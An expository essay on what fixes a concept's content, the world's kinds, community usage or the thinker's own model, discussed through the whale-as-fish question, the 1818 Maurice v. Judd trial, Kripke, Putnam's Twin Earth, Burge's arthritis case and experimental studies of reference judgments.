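# What fixes the content of a concept: the world's own categories or the thinker's learned model

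## The question and the terms it needs

When someone thinks "that is a fish", the content of the thought determines which animals would make it true. Metasemantics is the theory of what gives a word or a mental state its content. In one family of answers, content depends on the thinker's surroundings, such as how nature divides into kinds or how a community uses its words. In another, it depends on the thinker's internal model, which is the structure a learner builds from experience and uses to predict, classify and infer.

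In this debate, a concept is a reusable element of thought. The concept FISH (capital letters mark concepts, not words) is part of the thought that salmon are fish, the thought that this pond has no fish in it, and many others. The content of a thought is what it is about or, in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* (2002), the way it represents the world as being. A thought's truth conditions are the ways the world would have to be for it to be true. A concept is neither true nor false, so its content is what it contributes to the truth conditions of the thoughts that contain it. Its extension is the set of things it is true of, which for FISH is all fish. Concepts with the same extension can differ in content. If every animal with a heart also has kidneys, then CREATURE WITH A HEART and CREATURE WITH KIDNEYS have the same extension, but they are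 about different organs.

### One whale, three verdicts

A four-year-old has learned about animals from picture books, an aquarium and a fishmonger's, but has never heard of whales. Her learned model groups together animals that have fins and a tail and live in water, so when a whale surfaces beside her ferry, she groups it with salmon and sharks and thinks "that is a fish". Is her thought true?

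If biological kinds fix the content of her concept, FISH is true of whatever shares the underlying nature of the animals she learned it from, whether or not she knows what that nature is. Whales are mammals, so the thought is false, and she could not discover this by examining her own mind.

That textbook answer is less secure than it looks. Dupré's *Are Whales Fish?* points out that the supposedly scientific category of fish groups jawless, cartilaginous and bony fishes together with little biological reason. A shark and a salmon are barely more closely related to each other than either is to a lamprey. If "fish" is instead defined by descent alone, as a whole branch of the family tree, then mammals are fish, including whales, as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in a 2021 thread quoted in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*. The child's thought would then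 be true, but so would the same thought about a cow. Biology can therefore settle whether the child is right only after someone has specified which biological grouping to use.

Appealing to present usage more easily gives the result that the child's thought that whales are fish is false. Educated speakers refuse to apply the word "fish" to whales, and Dupré takes that refusal to be decisive and the only relevant evidence. He also draws the consequence, which most people resist, that whales were fish before usage changed, so a child with the same thought a few centuries ago would have been right.

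If the child's own sorting dispositions fix the content, her thought is true, since her model does group whales with fish. But this view has to leave room for mistakes. She might take a plastic bag in murky water for a fish, and a theory that makes the bag a fish because she takes it for one has gone wrong. Defenders can appeal to what she would say on reflection. *Linguistic Paternalism* (2007), a philosophical blog post, argues that a speaker can be wrong about her own meaning, but only by her own standards. Its example is Anne, who thinks "whales are fish" is true by definition. To check, we ask her to imagine that the big creatures in the ocean turn out to be warm-blooded and to breathe oxygen, and see what she then says. The same test can be applied to the child. If she would stop calling the whale a fish on hearing about its lungs and milk, her first verdict was false by her own standards;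 otherwise it stands.

### Maurice v. Judd

Much the same question came before a jury in New York in 1818. State law required inspectors to gauge, inspect and brand all fish oil on sale, and set a penalty of $25 a barrel for failing to comply. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, Samuel Judd had bought three barrels of uninspected whale oil. When the inspector James Maurice tried to collect the penalty, Judd answered that whale oil is not fish oil.

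The Mayor's Court heard the case on 30 and 31 December. Judd's lead witness, the naturalist and former senator Samuel Latham Mitchill, testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". This view was fairly new. Aristotle had separated whales from fish, but naturalists kept classing them together by habitat until Linnaeus's classification of 1758, according to *On Whales and Fish* (Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña, 2020). Comparative anatomists then began sorting animals by their bones and organs instead of their outward form. They found the bones of a hand inside the whale's fin, as D. Graham Burnett, the historian of the trial, told Najafi (2008) in *Cutting the World at Its Joints*.

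The two whalemen who testified disagreed. One, a captain who was proud of reading the encyclopedia, said that whales are obviously not fish, while the other said that the industry had always talked of them as fish. A lawyer reminded one of the scientific witnesses that most people "neither fish, manufacture, nor philosophize", and asked whether he had ever thought their opinion worth attention.

Richard Riker, who presided, told the jurors that they must find for Judd if they concluded either that whales are not fish or that whale oil is not fish oil. They took fifteen minutes to find for Maurice. The legislature soon limited inspection to fish liver oil, but Riker refused Judd a new trial, reasoning that the change confirmed that the old law had covered whale oil.

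The case is useful to philosophers because ignorance of anatomy does not explain the verdict. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña note that the jurors did not question that whales are mammals. The jurors applied their established use of "fish" for animals of the sea.

### Concepts and conceptions

The child on the ferry believes that fish have fins, that they are cold to the touch, and perhaps that they never sleep. She also remembers some examples and is good at spotting new ones. All this makes up her conception of fish. A conception is the set of beliefs, examples and recognition habits that one person attaches to a concept, and it can be mistaken. Much of the disagreement between the rival theories is about whether a concept's content can differ from what the thinker's conception suggests.

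In *Concepts in the Semantic Triangle*, the psychologist Hampton (2015) traces the need for a separate word to Georges Rey, who proposed it in 1983 to account for mistaken beliefs. Many people believe that snakes are slimy. If the concept SNAKE were simply whatever people understand by the term, then "snakes are slimy" would be true because people believe it, whatever real snakes are like. If everyone in a community believed it, SNAKE would be true of nothing, since no snake is slimy. More plausibly, these people are thinking about real snakes and are wrong about them.

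Someone who thinks the conception fixes content can still reply that only part of it does, the part that belongs in a dictionary rather than an encyclopedia. For the concept of a snake, that part would include being a legless reptile but not being a source of handbags. However, Hampton reports that psychologists have found no good way to draw this line from people's responses. All species of bird have two legs and only some fly, yet people describing birds mention the two features equally often and rate them equally important.

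What fixes a concept's content is also a separate question from how people acquire the concept. Khalidi (2023), in *Concepts*, complains that research programmes often conflate several questions: what gives a concept its content, how people acquire it, what it takes to possess it, and what happens in the brain when someone uses it. The child may have learned FISH entirely from picture books, but it does not follow that picture books determine which things the concept is true of.

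### Inside or outside, shared or not

Internalism is the view that content, or one important kind of it, depends only on the thinker's intrinsic properties, which are those independent of the thinker's surroundings. A penny's shape is intrinsic, for example, but its being in someone's pocket is not. Internalists therefore hold that two thinkers alike in every intrinsic respect must have thoughts with the same content, wherever they live. Content that such duplicates must share is called narrow content. Externalists hold that duplicates can differ in the content of their thoughts.

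Suppose the child has an exact internal duplicate in a whaling town where everyone uses "fish" to cover whales, though nobody has mentioned this to her. Both girls see a whale and think "that is a fish". If the community's usage fixes content, the first girl thinks something false and the second something true, so the content differs and externalism holds. If the girls' own sorting dispositions fix it, they think the same thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* explains that the best-known arguments for externalism rest on pairs like this one, which differ in either their physical surroundings (Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth) or their community's usage (Tyler Burge's cases).

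Internalists can accept that the world shapes the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* contrasts mosquito bites with cancer. A mark on the skin is a mosquito bite only if a mosquito made it, so a surgeon's perfect copy is not one. Radiation from outside can cause cancer, but cancer is an internal state, and anyone with the same cells has it, whatever the cause. Internalists think content is like cancer in this respect. Their view is therefore compatible with the child's model having come from her experience of real fish.

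Philosophers remain divided. *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate* (Gertler, 2012) cites a 2009 survey in which a bare majority of them called themselves externalists. On compromise views, a single belief has both a narrow content and a content that depends on the thinker's surroundings.

People often run this dispute together with another, about whether concepts answer to one set of categories for everybody. A universal ontology would be a single correct set of categories that belongs to no particular thinker. It is tempting to suppose that externalists must believe in one and that internalists must think everyone has private meanings. Neither follows, because the two questions cut across each other:

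| | Universal | Particular to a thinker or group |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside the head** | Natural kinds: groupings such as gold or water, held to exist whether or not anyone classifies by them | Community usage: how the speakers of some time and place apply their words |
| **Inside the head** | An innate stock of concepts that all human beings have | A personal learned model, built from one learner's experience |

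A standard outside the thinker's head can be local to one trade, as it was among American whalers of the 1820s and 1830s. Burnett told Najafi that they mostly reserved "whale" for species they could sell, so a whaleman could record "lots of finbacks and sulphur-bottoms, but no whales". A sulphur-bottom is a blue whale, but a newcomer who called one a whale would have been wrong by the ship's standards, whatever was in his head, though an anatomist ashore would have agreed with him.

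"Universal" also means something weaker in the bottom row than in the top. An innate stock of concepts would be common to human beings, but a creature with a different inheritance might lack it. If natural kinds exist, they are there for every thinker to pick out, and so are what David Lewis called natural properties, those that mark real similarity among things.

The logician Gottlob Frege held a view that does not sit easily in the table. Alongside the thing an expression refers to, he recognised its sense, the particular way in which the expression presents that thing. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" refer to one man but differ in sense, which is why it can be news to someone that Orwell was Blair. "Pegasus" has a sense and refers to nothing. Philosophers who identify concepts with senses, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* explains, take them to be abstract objects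 and not anything mental. They lie outside every head, but not in the physical or social surroundings either, and any thinker can in principle grasp them. Christopher Peacocke, a recent defender, counts it an advantage that there can then be concepts no human being will ever acquire. (Frege himself used "concept" for what a predicate refers to, and "thought" for a proposition, not a state of mind.)

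Senses are abstract, so they have no effects, and critics object that "grasping" one is only a metaphor for a relation that nobody has explained. In the whale example, there may be one sense that covers whales and another that does not, both equally available to the child. Something must determine that she grasps the first and not the second, and the candidates are the ones already in the table.

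### What depends on the answer

Whether two people can disagree depends on what fixes the content of their concepts. Hampton imagines Joanna, a zoo keeper who believes that snakes are dry, and Katy, who believes that they are slimy. If each woman's beliefs fix the content of her concept, they have different concepts, and the sentences they accept do not contradict each other. If actual snakes fix the content of both concepts, the women have an ordinary dispute, which either could settle by touching a snake.

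The philosopher Mark Sainsbury found the same problem in the New York verdict. Phillips's *Cetacean semantics* presents Sainsbury's dilemma and then replies to it. If the jurors were wrong that whales are fish, this conflicts with the principle that a community's use of a word determines its meaning, because New Yorkers did use "fish" for whales. If the jurors meant something different by "fish", then they and their modern critics don't contradict each other. Yet the people in the courtroom thought they really disagreed, and most readers today think the jury got it wrong.

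Phillips replies that the court had to decide what "fish oil" meant in a statute, not whether whales are fish. Merchants distinguished fish oil from whale oil as sharply as molasses from sugar, so the jury erred by the usage of the trade, though not by the general usage of the time. This resolves the legal puzzle, but only because a statute has an intended meaning to look for, and two children on a ferry arguing about whether whales are fish have no statute to interpret.

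Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña think the pull in both directions is genuine, and they compare "fish" with "dead" and "fruit". People once pronounced patients dead whom doctors could have revived. Those pronouncements followed the accepted signs of death but were still false, because speakers always intended "dead" to pick out the real, irreversible condition. In 1893, by contrast, the US Supreme Court classed tomatoes as vegetables for customs purposes, though it knew they were botanically fruit. Few people find that mistaken, because the kitchen use of "fruit" is legitimate alongside the botanist's. In 1818 "fish" resembled both words, so the verdict can seem wrong at one moment and right at another.

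Whether a machine can think about what people think about is also at stake. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) raises the question for systems that produce fluent language, and notes that people have asked it of animals and infants too. How to answer it depends on which standard is right. If community usage fixes content, the answer depends on whether the system counts as a participant in that usage. If contact with natural kinds is necessary, it depends on whether text written by people who have seen fish provides enough contact. If an internal model fixes content, someone has to compare the machine's model with a human one. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever consider the further possibility that AI systems have contents alien to ours, and that a theory of what fixes those contents would have to be fundamentally different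 from any that philosophers have devised for human beings.

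## Reference fixed by the environment and by other speakers

If two people can be alike inside and still have thoughts about different things, externalists need to explain how their surroundings make the difference. Their usual explanation was first developed for proper names, as an alternative to the description theory. On that theory, a speaker associates a name with properties she believes its bearer has, and the name refers to whoever has most of them, weighted by importance.

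### Names and chains of speakers

Many people know nothing about the logician Kurt Gödel except that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In *Naming and Necessity*, which he gave as lectures in 1970, Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt actually did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and was given the credit. On the description theory, people who say "Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" are then referring to Schmidt, since he fits the description, and what they say is true. Kripke thinks they are referring to Gödel and saying something false about him.

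Kripke also gave real examples. If a name referred to whoever fit the speaker's description, people who know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of the standard axioms for the natural numbers would be using his name to refer to Richard Dedekind, who apparently discovered them first. Someone who can say only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something" has not described anyone in particular, but still refers to Feynman.

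A description theorist might choose a safer description, such as "the man to whom most people attribute the theorem". Kripke objects that this is circular, because people can attribute the theorem to Gödel only if they can already refer to him. If everyone uses "Gödel" to mean the man to whom everyone else attributes the theorem, nobody has settled who that man is.

His own account starts with a first naming, or "baptism". Someone introduces the name, usually by pointing to the thing but sometimes by describing it. Urbain Le Verrier may have named Neptune before anyone had seen it, by describing it as the planet disturbing the orbits of certain other planets. The description picks out the planet but is not what the name means, because Neptune would still have been Neptune if something had knocked it off course and it had not disturbed those orbits.

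Other people then pick up the name, and each intends to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. A man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark lacks this intention, so he does not refer to the emperor, even though the aardvark got its name partly because of him. Reference depends on the actual chain of speakers, not on what anyone remembers of it. A speaker who learned "Cicero" from people talking about the Roman orator still refers to the orator, even if she misremembers learning it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy.

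Kripke calls this a better picture, not a theory, and lists some gaps. A chain may lead from "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but children who use the name probably aren't talking about him. The account also depends on speakers' intentions to keep the same reference, so it takes the notion of reference for granted. It explains how later speakers come to share an existing reference, but relies mostly on the first naming to establish that reference.

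### Twin Earth

A word like "water" has to apply to far more than the samples people have pointed to. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Putnam argues that when someone points to a glass and explains that "this liquid is water", the word applies to anything that is the same liquid as what is in the glass. Being the same liquid means sharing its important physical properties, which scientists may take centuries to discover. The speaker also assumes that the glass contains the same stuff as most of what the community calls "water", and takes the explanation back if it turns out to contain gin.

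Defining water as the same liquid as whatever fills a certain glass can be read in two ways. Something in an imagined world might count as water if it is the same liquid as what fills the glass in that world, or only if it is the same liquid as what fills the glass in the actual world. Putnam defends the second reading. If the actual glass contains H2O, then nothing without that composition is water in any possible world, although people had to discover the composition by experiment. He compares "water" to "I" and "here", whose reference depends on who is speaking and where. Roughly, water is whatever is the same liquid as the stuff around here.

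His thought experiment involves a distant planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H2O. It has a long and complicated formula, abbreviated XYZ, but it looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750 nobody on either planet knows any chemistry that could tell the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth and has an exact double on Twin Earth, who also says "water". The argument, extended from words to beliefs, runs as follows:

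1. In 1750, Oscar and his twin are alike in every internal respect.
2. Oscar's word "water" is true only of H2O, and his twin's word "water" is true only of XYZ. (This is the premise that internalists most directly deny.)
3. So two speakers can be alike internally although their words differ in extension.
4. If two words differ in extension, they differ in meaning.
5. So what a speaker's word means does not depend only on his internal state.
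6. The beliefs that Oscar and his twin express with these words have the same truth conditions as their sentences.
7. So their beliefs differ in content, although the two men are alike internally.

Putnam argued for the fifth step, with the slogan that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge then pointed out that the argument also applies to beliefs. The first premise is not strictly true, because human bodies are mostly water, but another of Putnam's examples avoids this problem. On a different Twin Earth, people make their pots from molybdenum and call it "aluminium", and only a metallurgist could tell the two metals apart.

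The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Putnam supports it with the case of Archimedes, who had fewer ways of testing for gold than we have. Suppose a piece of metal passed every ancient test but would fail a modern one. Putnam thinks Archimedes would have been wrong to call it gold. He would have been right if "gold" meant whatever passes the tests of the day, but then the word would have changed its meaning with each improvement in chemistry. If we had melted the piece in front of him and shown that it separated into two metals, he would have begun to doubt that it was gold. So Archimedes himself took "gold" to refer to something with a hidden nature, and his tests to be only evidence of it.

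This defence depends on a factual claim about what speakers intend. Putnam acknowledges that someone might expect Archimedes to answer that the differences don't matter, since the metal has every property needed to be gold. Critics of the second premise make a similar point about water. Peter Unger suggests that XYZ may be another kind of water. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eddy Zemach doubts that a speaker in 1750 who pointed at the water "around here" would have singled out H2O. He thinks Putnam only stipulates that "water" had its modern extension before modern chemistry.

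Others accept the second premise but reject a later step in the argument. "I" refers to different people when different people say it, yet we naturally say that it has one meaning. If "water" works the same way, Oscar and his twin could share a meaning, and perhaps a kind of narrow content, that picks out H2O on one planet and XYZ on the other. Jerry Fodor defended this kind of view, and two-dimensional semantics formalizes a similar idea.

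### The "qua" problem

Even if we accept the verdict about Twin Earth, pointing at a sample does not seem enough to produce it. The water in the glass is also a liquid, a drink and a compound of hydrogen, so a speaker who points at it is in causal contact with a member of each kind. Something else has to make the sample relevant as water and not as a drink. Philosophers call this the qua problem, after the Latin word for "as".

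More samples help to some extent. If people teach a word using lakes and rain as well as glasses of water, it probably doesn't mean "drink". But kinds nest inside one another. Every sample of water is also a sample of liquid, so more samples of water can't rule out the meaning "liquid". The child on the ferry has the same difficulty, because the salmon and sharks from which she learned "fish" are also all vertebrates and animals.

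Putnam's explanation of "water" contains part of an answer, because the speaker says or implies "this liquid". Putnam calls a word like "liquid" a marker, and he thinks "animal" does the same job for "tiger". If I point to a tiger and say "this animal", the marker rules out that I am naming a colour or a position in the zoo, but it leaves open whether I am naming tigers, Bengal tigers or big cats. I must therefore also have some idea of how alike two animals have to be to count as the same kind. The environment then supplies the nature that animals of that kind share.

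This answer gives the thinker's mind a part in fixing reference, which concedes something to the description theory. It also creates a difficulty, because markers can be wrong. A sailor who introduced the word "whale" with "this fish is a whale" would surely have named whales, even though whales are not fish. Kripke discusses a similar case in a note, where someone names Phosphorus as "the morning star", though it is a planet. He suggests that where a more cautious description is available, that description really fixes the reference. The sailor could presumably fall back on "this animal", but we then have to explain which of his beliefs he would fall back on, and that depends on him.

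D. H. Mellor doubts that samples fix the reference of kind words at all. Botanists choose specimens to fit what they already know about a species, so in his view usage constrains the samples, not the other way round. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later externalists have responded by giving less weight to a single act of naming and allowing the reference of a kind word to shift over time.

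### Elms, beeches and experts

Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that he thought of each only as a common deciduous tree. Yet when he used the words, "elm" referred to elms and "beech" to beeches. His conception of the two trees could not explain this difference in reference. He could not have fixed it by pointing either, since he would not have known which tree to point at.

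Putnam's explanation is that speakers divide the work of using a language, much as they divide other work. Gold matters to people who wear wedding rings, people who sell them and people who test them. Only the testers need a reliable way of telling whether something is gold, and the others can rely on them. Putnam hypothesizes that every linguistic community has some words that work like this. He compares such a word to a steamship, which needs a crew, and not to a hammer, which one person can use alone.

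In the original Twin Earth case, the liquid itself makes the difference, because in 1750 there were no experts on the composition of water to rely on. In the elm case, both trees grow in the speaker's surroundings, so their nature alone could not make his word "elm" true of one and his word "beech" true of the other, and the difference comes from other people's usage.

Relying on others in this way is called deference. A speaker defers when they use a word intending it to mean what others, often experts, mean by it. O'Madagain's *Outsourcing Concepts* describes how much people learn through deference. In his example, a reliable friend tells him that the linden trees in Leipzig are lovely. He seems to know this from then on, even though he has to ask which trees are the lindens when he gets there.

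It is less clear what someone who defers has in mind. One common answer is that a person who doesn't know what narcolepsy is uses the word to mean "whatever the experts around here mean by 'narcolepsy'". This would suit internalists, because the person would then have a definite description in mind. O'Madagain thinks this answer attributes the wrong thoughts to such people. A small child can learn that the stove runs on gas without having any concept of meaning or reference. If a doctor and her patient disagree about whether narcolepsy is a disease of the nose, they should be considering the same thought, but the doctor is surely not thinking about whatever experts mean by the word.

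O'Madagain adds an example in which a neighbour tells me that artichokes cure arthritis. Even if I know only that artichokes are some kind of vegetable, I can go to the grocer and ask for some. If another neighbour tells me the same thing in Uzbek, which I don't speak, I can believe that whatever she said is true, but this won't help me treat my arthritis. O'Madagain concludes that deferring involves more than trusting someone else's words, and suggests that other people store part of the knowledge behind our concepts, much as a notebook can store part of what someone remembers.

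### Burge's arthritis case

In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) uses deference to argue that the content of thoughts, like that of words, depends on the community. The argument has three stages.

The first describes an ordinary patient who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it. He believes that it is worse in his wrists than in his ankles, and that it is better to have than liver cancer. He tells his doctor that he fears it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so it cannot be in the thigh. The patient is surprised but gives up his belief, and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

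In the second stage, we imagine that only things outside his body had been different. He has the same physical history, hears the same words and feels the same pains, up to the moment when he speaks to the doctor. But in this community, doctors, dictionary writers and informed laymen use "arthritis" for various rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh.

In the third stage, Burge argues that the patient in the imagined situation does not believe he has arthritis in his thigh, because nobody in that community has a word that means arthritis and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the concept. He believes he has some other condition, which philosophers often call "tharthritis", and he may well be right. Since the patient is internally the same in both situations, the difference in what he believes must come from the people around him.

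Burge's argument applies beyond natural kinds because it varies only a convention, whereas Twin Earth requires a kind whose inner constitution could differ while everything on the surface stayed the same. His argument works for any word that a person can partly misunderstand while still using it to say what he thinks, provided that the community could have used the word in the way he misunderstands it. For example, someone can be wrong about what counts as a sofa, even though sofas have no hidden chemistry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Burge's list of suitable words, which includes colour adjectives, terms for social roles and historical styles, and verbs of action.

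The argument from the arthritis case may not apply to every concept. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, denies that the case shows anything about all general terms. Brian Loar's work suggests a narrower limit, that the argument covers only concepts for which people defer to others. Someone who believes that something exists, for example, does not seem to rely on experts about "something". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that it is hard to imagine an internal duplicate of this person who lacks that belief, whatever the duplicate's neighbours mean by the word.

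The most common objection, aimed at the first stage, is that the patient may never have had the concept ARTHRITIS but a slightly different one, THARTHRITIS, which also applies to ailments in the thigh. Kent Bach argues that the patient's odd inferences are evidence for this. Tim Crane adds that the patient has the same dispositions in both situations, so there is no reason to give him different concepts. On Crane's view, the patient truly believes in both situations that he has tharthritis, and in the actual one he merely uses the wrong word for it.

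Burge can reply that Crane's account does not fit the patient's behavior. If the patient's belief was true all along, he had no reason to give it up when the doctor corrected him, yet he did, and he started to wonder what was wrong with his thigh. Crane can answer that the patient gave up only a belief about the word "arthritis". But patients would often deny that they had been thinking about words, and we normally report their beliefs with the words they use.

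Both sides can account for the dispositions the patients share. Each patient is disposed to take a doctor's word for what arthritis is, and their doctors would tell them different things. Burge holds that this disposition gives the patient the community's concept even before he consults a doctor, while Crane holds that it only makes him ready to acquire that concept later. Burge does concede that a person who only partly understands a term also has some other notion that more or less captures his understanding, so internalists can still say that this notion, not the community's concept, explains what he does.

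### From Twin Earth to beliefs

In *Other Bodies* (1982), Burge also applied Twin Earth directly to beliefs. Dierig (2025), in *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, finds two arguments in Burge's paper that Oscar's twin has no beliefs about water. He accepts the conclusion but rejects both arguments.

One argument is that the twin has never been in contact with water and has no word for it, so he could not have acquired the concept. Dierig answers that this assumes a theory of how people acquire concepts, which Burge does not defend. The other argument supposes that the twin believes there is water nearby. His belief would be false and Oscar's matching belief true, even though the two men formed their beliefs in the same way and get on equally well. But their success may not depend on whether these beliefs are true. If the stuff in Oscar's own taps were XYZ, his belief that there is water nearby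 would be false, and he would get on just as well.

Dierig's proposed replacement starts from Kripke's principle that a speaker who sincerely and on reflection assents to a sentence believes what it expresses. If the speaker uses another language, we report the belief by translating the sentence. The twin assents to "There is water within one kilometre". His sentence is true, because his word refers to XYZ. The English sentence that sounds the same would be false of his surroundings, because XYZ is not water. A correct translation never turns a true sentence into a false one, so we cannot translate his word as "water". We need a new word, such as "twater", and he expresses the belief that there is twater within one kilometre.

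An internalist might reply that Oscar and his twin each hold both beliefs, although each can express only one of them. She could justify this by claiming that if someone associates the same images and ways of recognising things with two concepts, then whatever he believes using one concept he also believes using the other. Dierig tests this principle on someone who cannot tell elms from beeches but knows they are different kinds of tree. When this person looks at a tree and says "this is an elm", the principle implies that he also believes it is a beech, which he does not. Dierig thinks we should not ascribe the extra beliefs without a better reason.

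He lists several assumptions that he does not defend, including that XYZ is not water and that causal chains determine what "water" refers to. Together, these assumptions amount to the second premise of the argument above. His argument makes it harder to accept that premise and still deny that Oscar and his twin have different beliefs. It gives people who think XYZ would be water no reason to change their minds.

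### Knowing one's own thoughts

Oscar can apparently know what he is thinking without doing any research into his surroundings. If the content of his thought depends on those surroundings, it is not obvious how. McKinsey (1991), in *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access*, turns this worry into three claims that he thinks cannot all be true:

- Oscar knows, without any empirical investigation, that he is thinking that water is wet.
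- His thinking so depends on some fact about things outside him.
- Nobody can know that fact without empirical investigation.

The three claims conflict on one meaning of "depends on" but not on another. Perhaps Oscar could not have existed without his actual mother. Then his thinking anything depends on her having existed, but he can know what he is thinking without knowing anything about her. In this sense of "depends", all three claims can be true. McKinsey replies that externalists need a different sense, because this one would make nearly every mental state, including pain, depend on the outside world. He argues that they must mean the outside fact follows from the idea of having such a thought, and that one could work this out by reasoning alone. But then Oscar could notice that he is thinking about water and deduce the fact about his surroundings without investigating them, which contradicts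 the third claim.

Burge answers the general worry by arguing that some thoughts about one's own thoughts are self-verifying. When Oscar thinks "I am thinking that water is wet", he thereby thinks that water is wet. Whatever fixes the content of that inner thought also fixes the content he attributes to it. If he had grown up on Twin Earth, both thoughts would be about twater. He therefore cannot attribute the wrong content to the inner thought, even if he doesn't know which planet he is on.

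This explains how the first claim can be true, but not why Oscar can't go on to make the deduction. Externalists usually respond by denying that any particular fact about his surroundings follows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Burge's view that people can form thoughts about a substance by hearing others theorise about it, even if there is none around them. Boghossian and others then ask what fixes the content of such thoughts. Boghossian imagines Dry Earth, where our duplicates have the illusion that a clear liquid fills the lakes and comes out of the taps. They have no samples, and no experts who have any. Sarah Sawyer and Bill Brewer accept the deduction and its surprising result, that we can know some facts about our surroundings just by reflecting on our thoughts.

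Self-verifying thoughts also cover less than people ordinarily take themselves to know, because they concern only what someone is thinking at this moment, not what he believed last year. Suppose someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep. Burge holds that Oscar's "water" thoughts would gradually come to be about twater as he lived there. Oscar would not notice the change and could not compare his new thoughts with his old ones. Sorgiovanni (2015) argues that, on Burge's own view of content, slow switches of this kind can undermine a person's knowledge of his own mind.

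### What ordinary speakers judge

The arguments so far have rested mostly on philosophers' own verdicts about imaginary cases. In *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style*, Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004) tested whether other people share these verdicts. Psychologists had found that East Asians tend to classify more by similarity, while Westerners attend more to causes. The researchers therefore predicted that Westerners would agree with Kripke more often.

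They gave four short stories in English to 31 Western students at Rutgers University and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong. Two followed the Gödel case. In one, John has heard only that Gödel proved the theorem, but Schmidt really proved it. Students had to say whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the person who discovered the theorem or the person who claimed the credit. On average, the Western students gave Kripke's answer to 1.13 of the two stories and the Chinese students to 0.63. The other two stories followed Kripke's Jonah case, in which nobody fits the description. For these, the Western students averaged 1.23 and the Chinese students 1.32, which is not a significant difference.

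The variation within each group matters as much as the gap between them. Western students gave Kripke's answer only a little more than half the time, even though philosophers had treated the case as almost beyond dispute.

*What is in a name* (2018) found the cultural difference in adults and in children as young as seven, so education after that age cannot be the cause. Participants were English and Chinese speakers in the United States and China, who judged whether statements about a Gödel-like case were true. In *The Reference of Proper Names*, Devitt and Porot (2018) got a different result when they tested how people use names instead of asking what names refer to. Earlier evidence had suggested that people sometimes use names descriptively, but seven of their eight tests did not reproduce this variation. They also concluded that small changes of wording can affect people's judgments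 about reference unpredictably.

The wording of the original question was plausibly ambiguous. Kripke had already noted that someone who says "Gödel" may be mainly interested in whoever proved the theorem, and may in that sense be talking about Schmidt, even though the name still refers to Gödel. A student who chose Schmidt might have meant only that the speaker was talking about Schmidt in this sense. Machery and colleagues accept that their two groups may have understood the question differently.

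Ding and Liu find that the description is also ambiguous. People may associate "Gödel" with having proved the theorem or with having the reputation of proving it, and someone who means the reputation could choose Gödel while using the name descriptively. By their count, this changes the proportion of people who really side with Kripke, though the difference between cultures remains. D'Agruma replies that reputation cannot fix the reference by itself, because the description is circular unless something else already connects the name to Gödel. If that connection is the chain of speakers, then Kripke is right about what fixes the reference. Kripke raised the same objection to "the man to whom most people attribute the theorem", and D'Agruma applies it to the experimental data.

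Experiments on words for natural kinds bear more directly on Twin Earth. In *Water Is Not H2O* (1994), the psychologist Barbara Malt asked people how much H2O they thought various liquids contained. They judged that tea contains more H2O than some liquids they call water, such as swamp water. Whether people call a liquid water seems to depend partly on where it comes from and what it is for. An externalist can reply that tea is mostly water with something added, and that how we name mixtures doesn't show that pure XYZ would be water.

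That reply does not help with *Water Is and Is Not H2O* (2020), in which Kevin Tobia, George Newman and Joshua Knobe asked about the Twin Earth liquid itself. People tended to agree that it is water in one sense but not in another. Jussi Haukioja, Mons Nyquist and Jussi Jylkkä likewise found, in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2021), that both appearance and underlying nature affect whether people apply a word for a kind, and that their judgments vary by degree with how similar the new sample is to familiar ones. If "water" has two uses, as "fruit" does in the kitchen and in botany, the second premise of the Twin Earth argument is true of only one of them.

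Noam Chomsky regards judgments of this kind as data about folk belief, with no useful role in a science of the mind. Philosophers often derive conclusions about other subjects from a theory of reference. Mallon, Machery and colleagues argue in *Against Arguments from Reference* that philosophers should stop doing this if the judgments that support such theories differ between cultures and between individuals.

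Externalists have some grounds to resist, because they think a speaker can be wrong about what her own words refer to. If a chain of speakers connects her use of "Gödel" to a particular man, her opinion about Schmidt does not change which man the name refers to. But whether she is part of the chain depends partly on her intentions, and Putnam's claim about Archimedes is also about intentions. Asking people what they would say about Schmidt is a reasonable, if imperfect, way to find out whether they intend to follow other speakers or to stick to a description. Asking about XYZ can similarly help show whether they care about a liquid's hidden nature or only about what it does.

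## Content fixed by a concept's role in the thinker's own model

Whether a speaker cares about a liquid's hidden nature or only about what it does is a fact about her own mind. Some philosophers think such facts fix the content of all concepts, or at least an important part of it. The best-known version of this view is conceptual role semantics, which holds that a concept has its content because of how the thinker uses it in perceiving, reasoning and deciding what to do.

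### A small network

The view is easiest to accept for logical concepts. *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* gives the example of a mental symbol AND. If accepting both P and Q leads someone to accept P AND Q, and accepting P AND Q leads her to accept each of them, then the symbol means "and". It doesn't also have to match an object. The view also fits groups of related scientific terms. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, points out that students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by using them to solve problems, and not from definitions in words they already knew.

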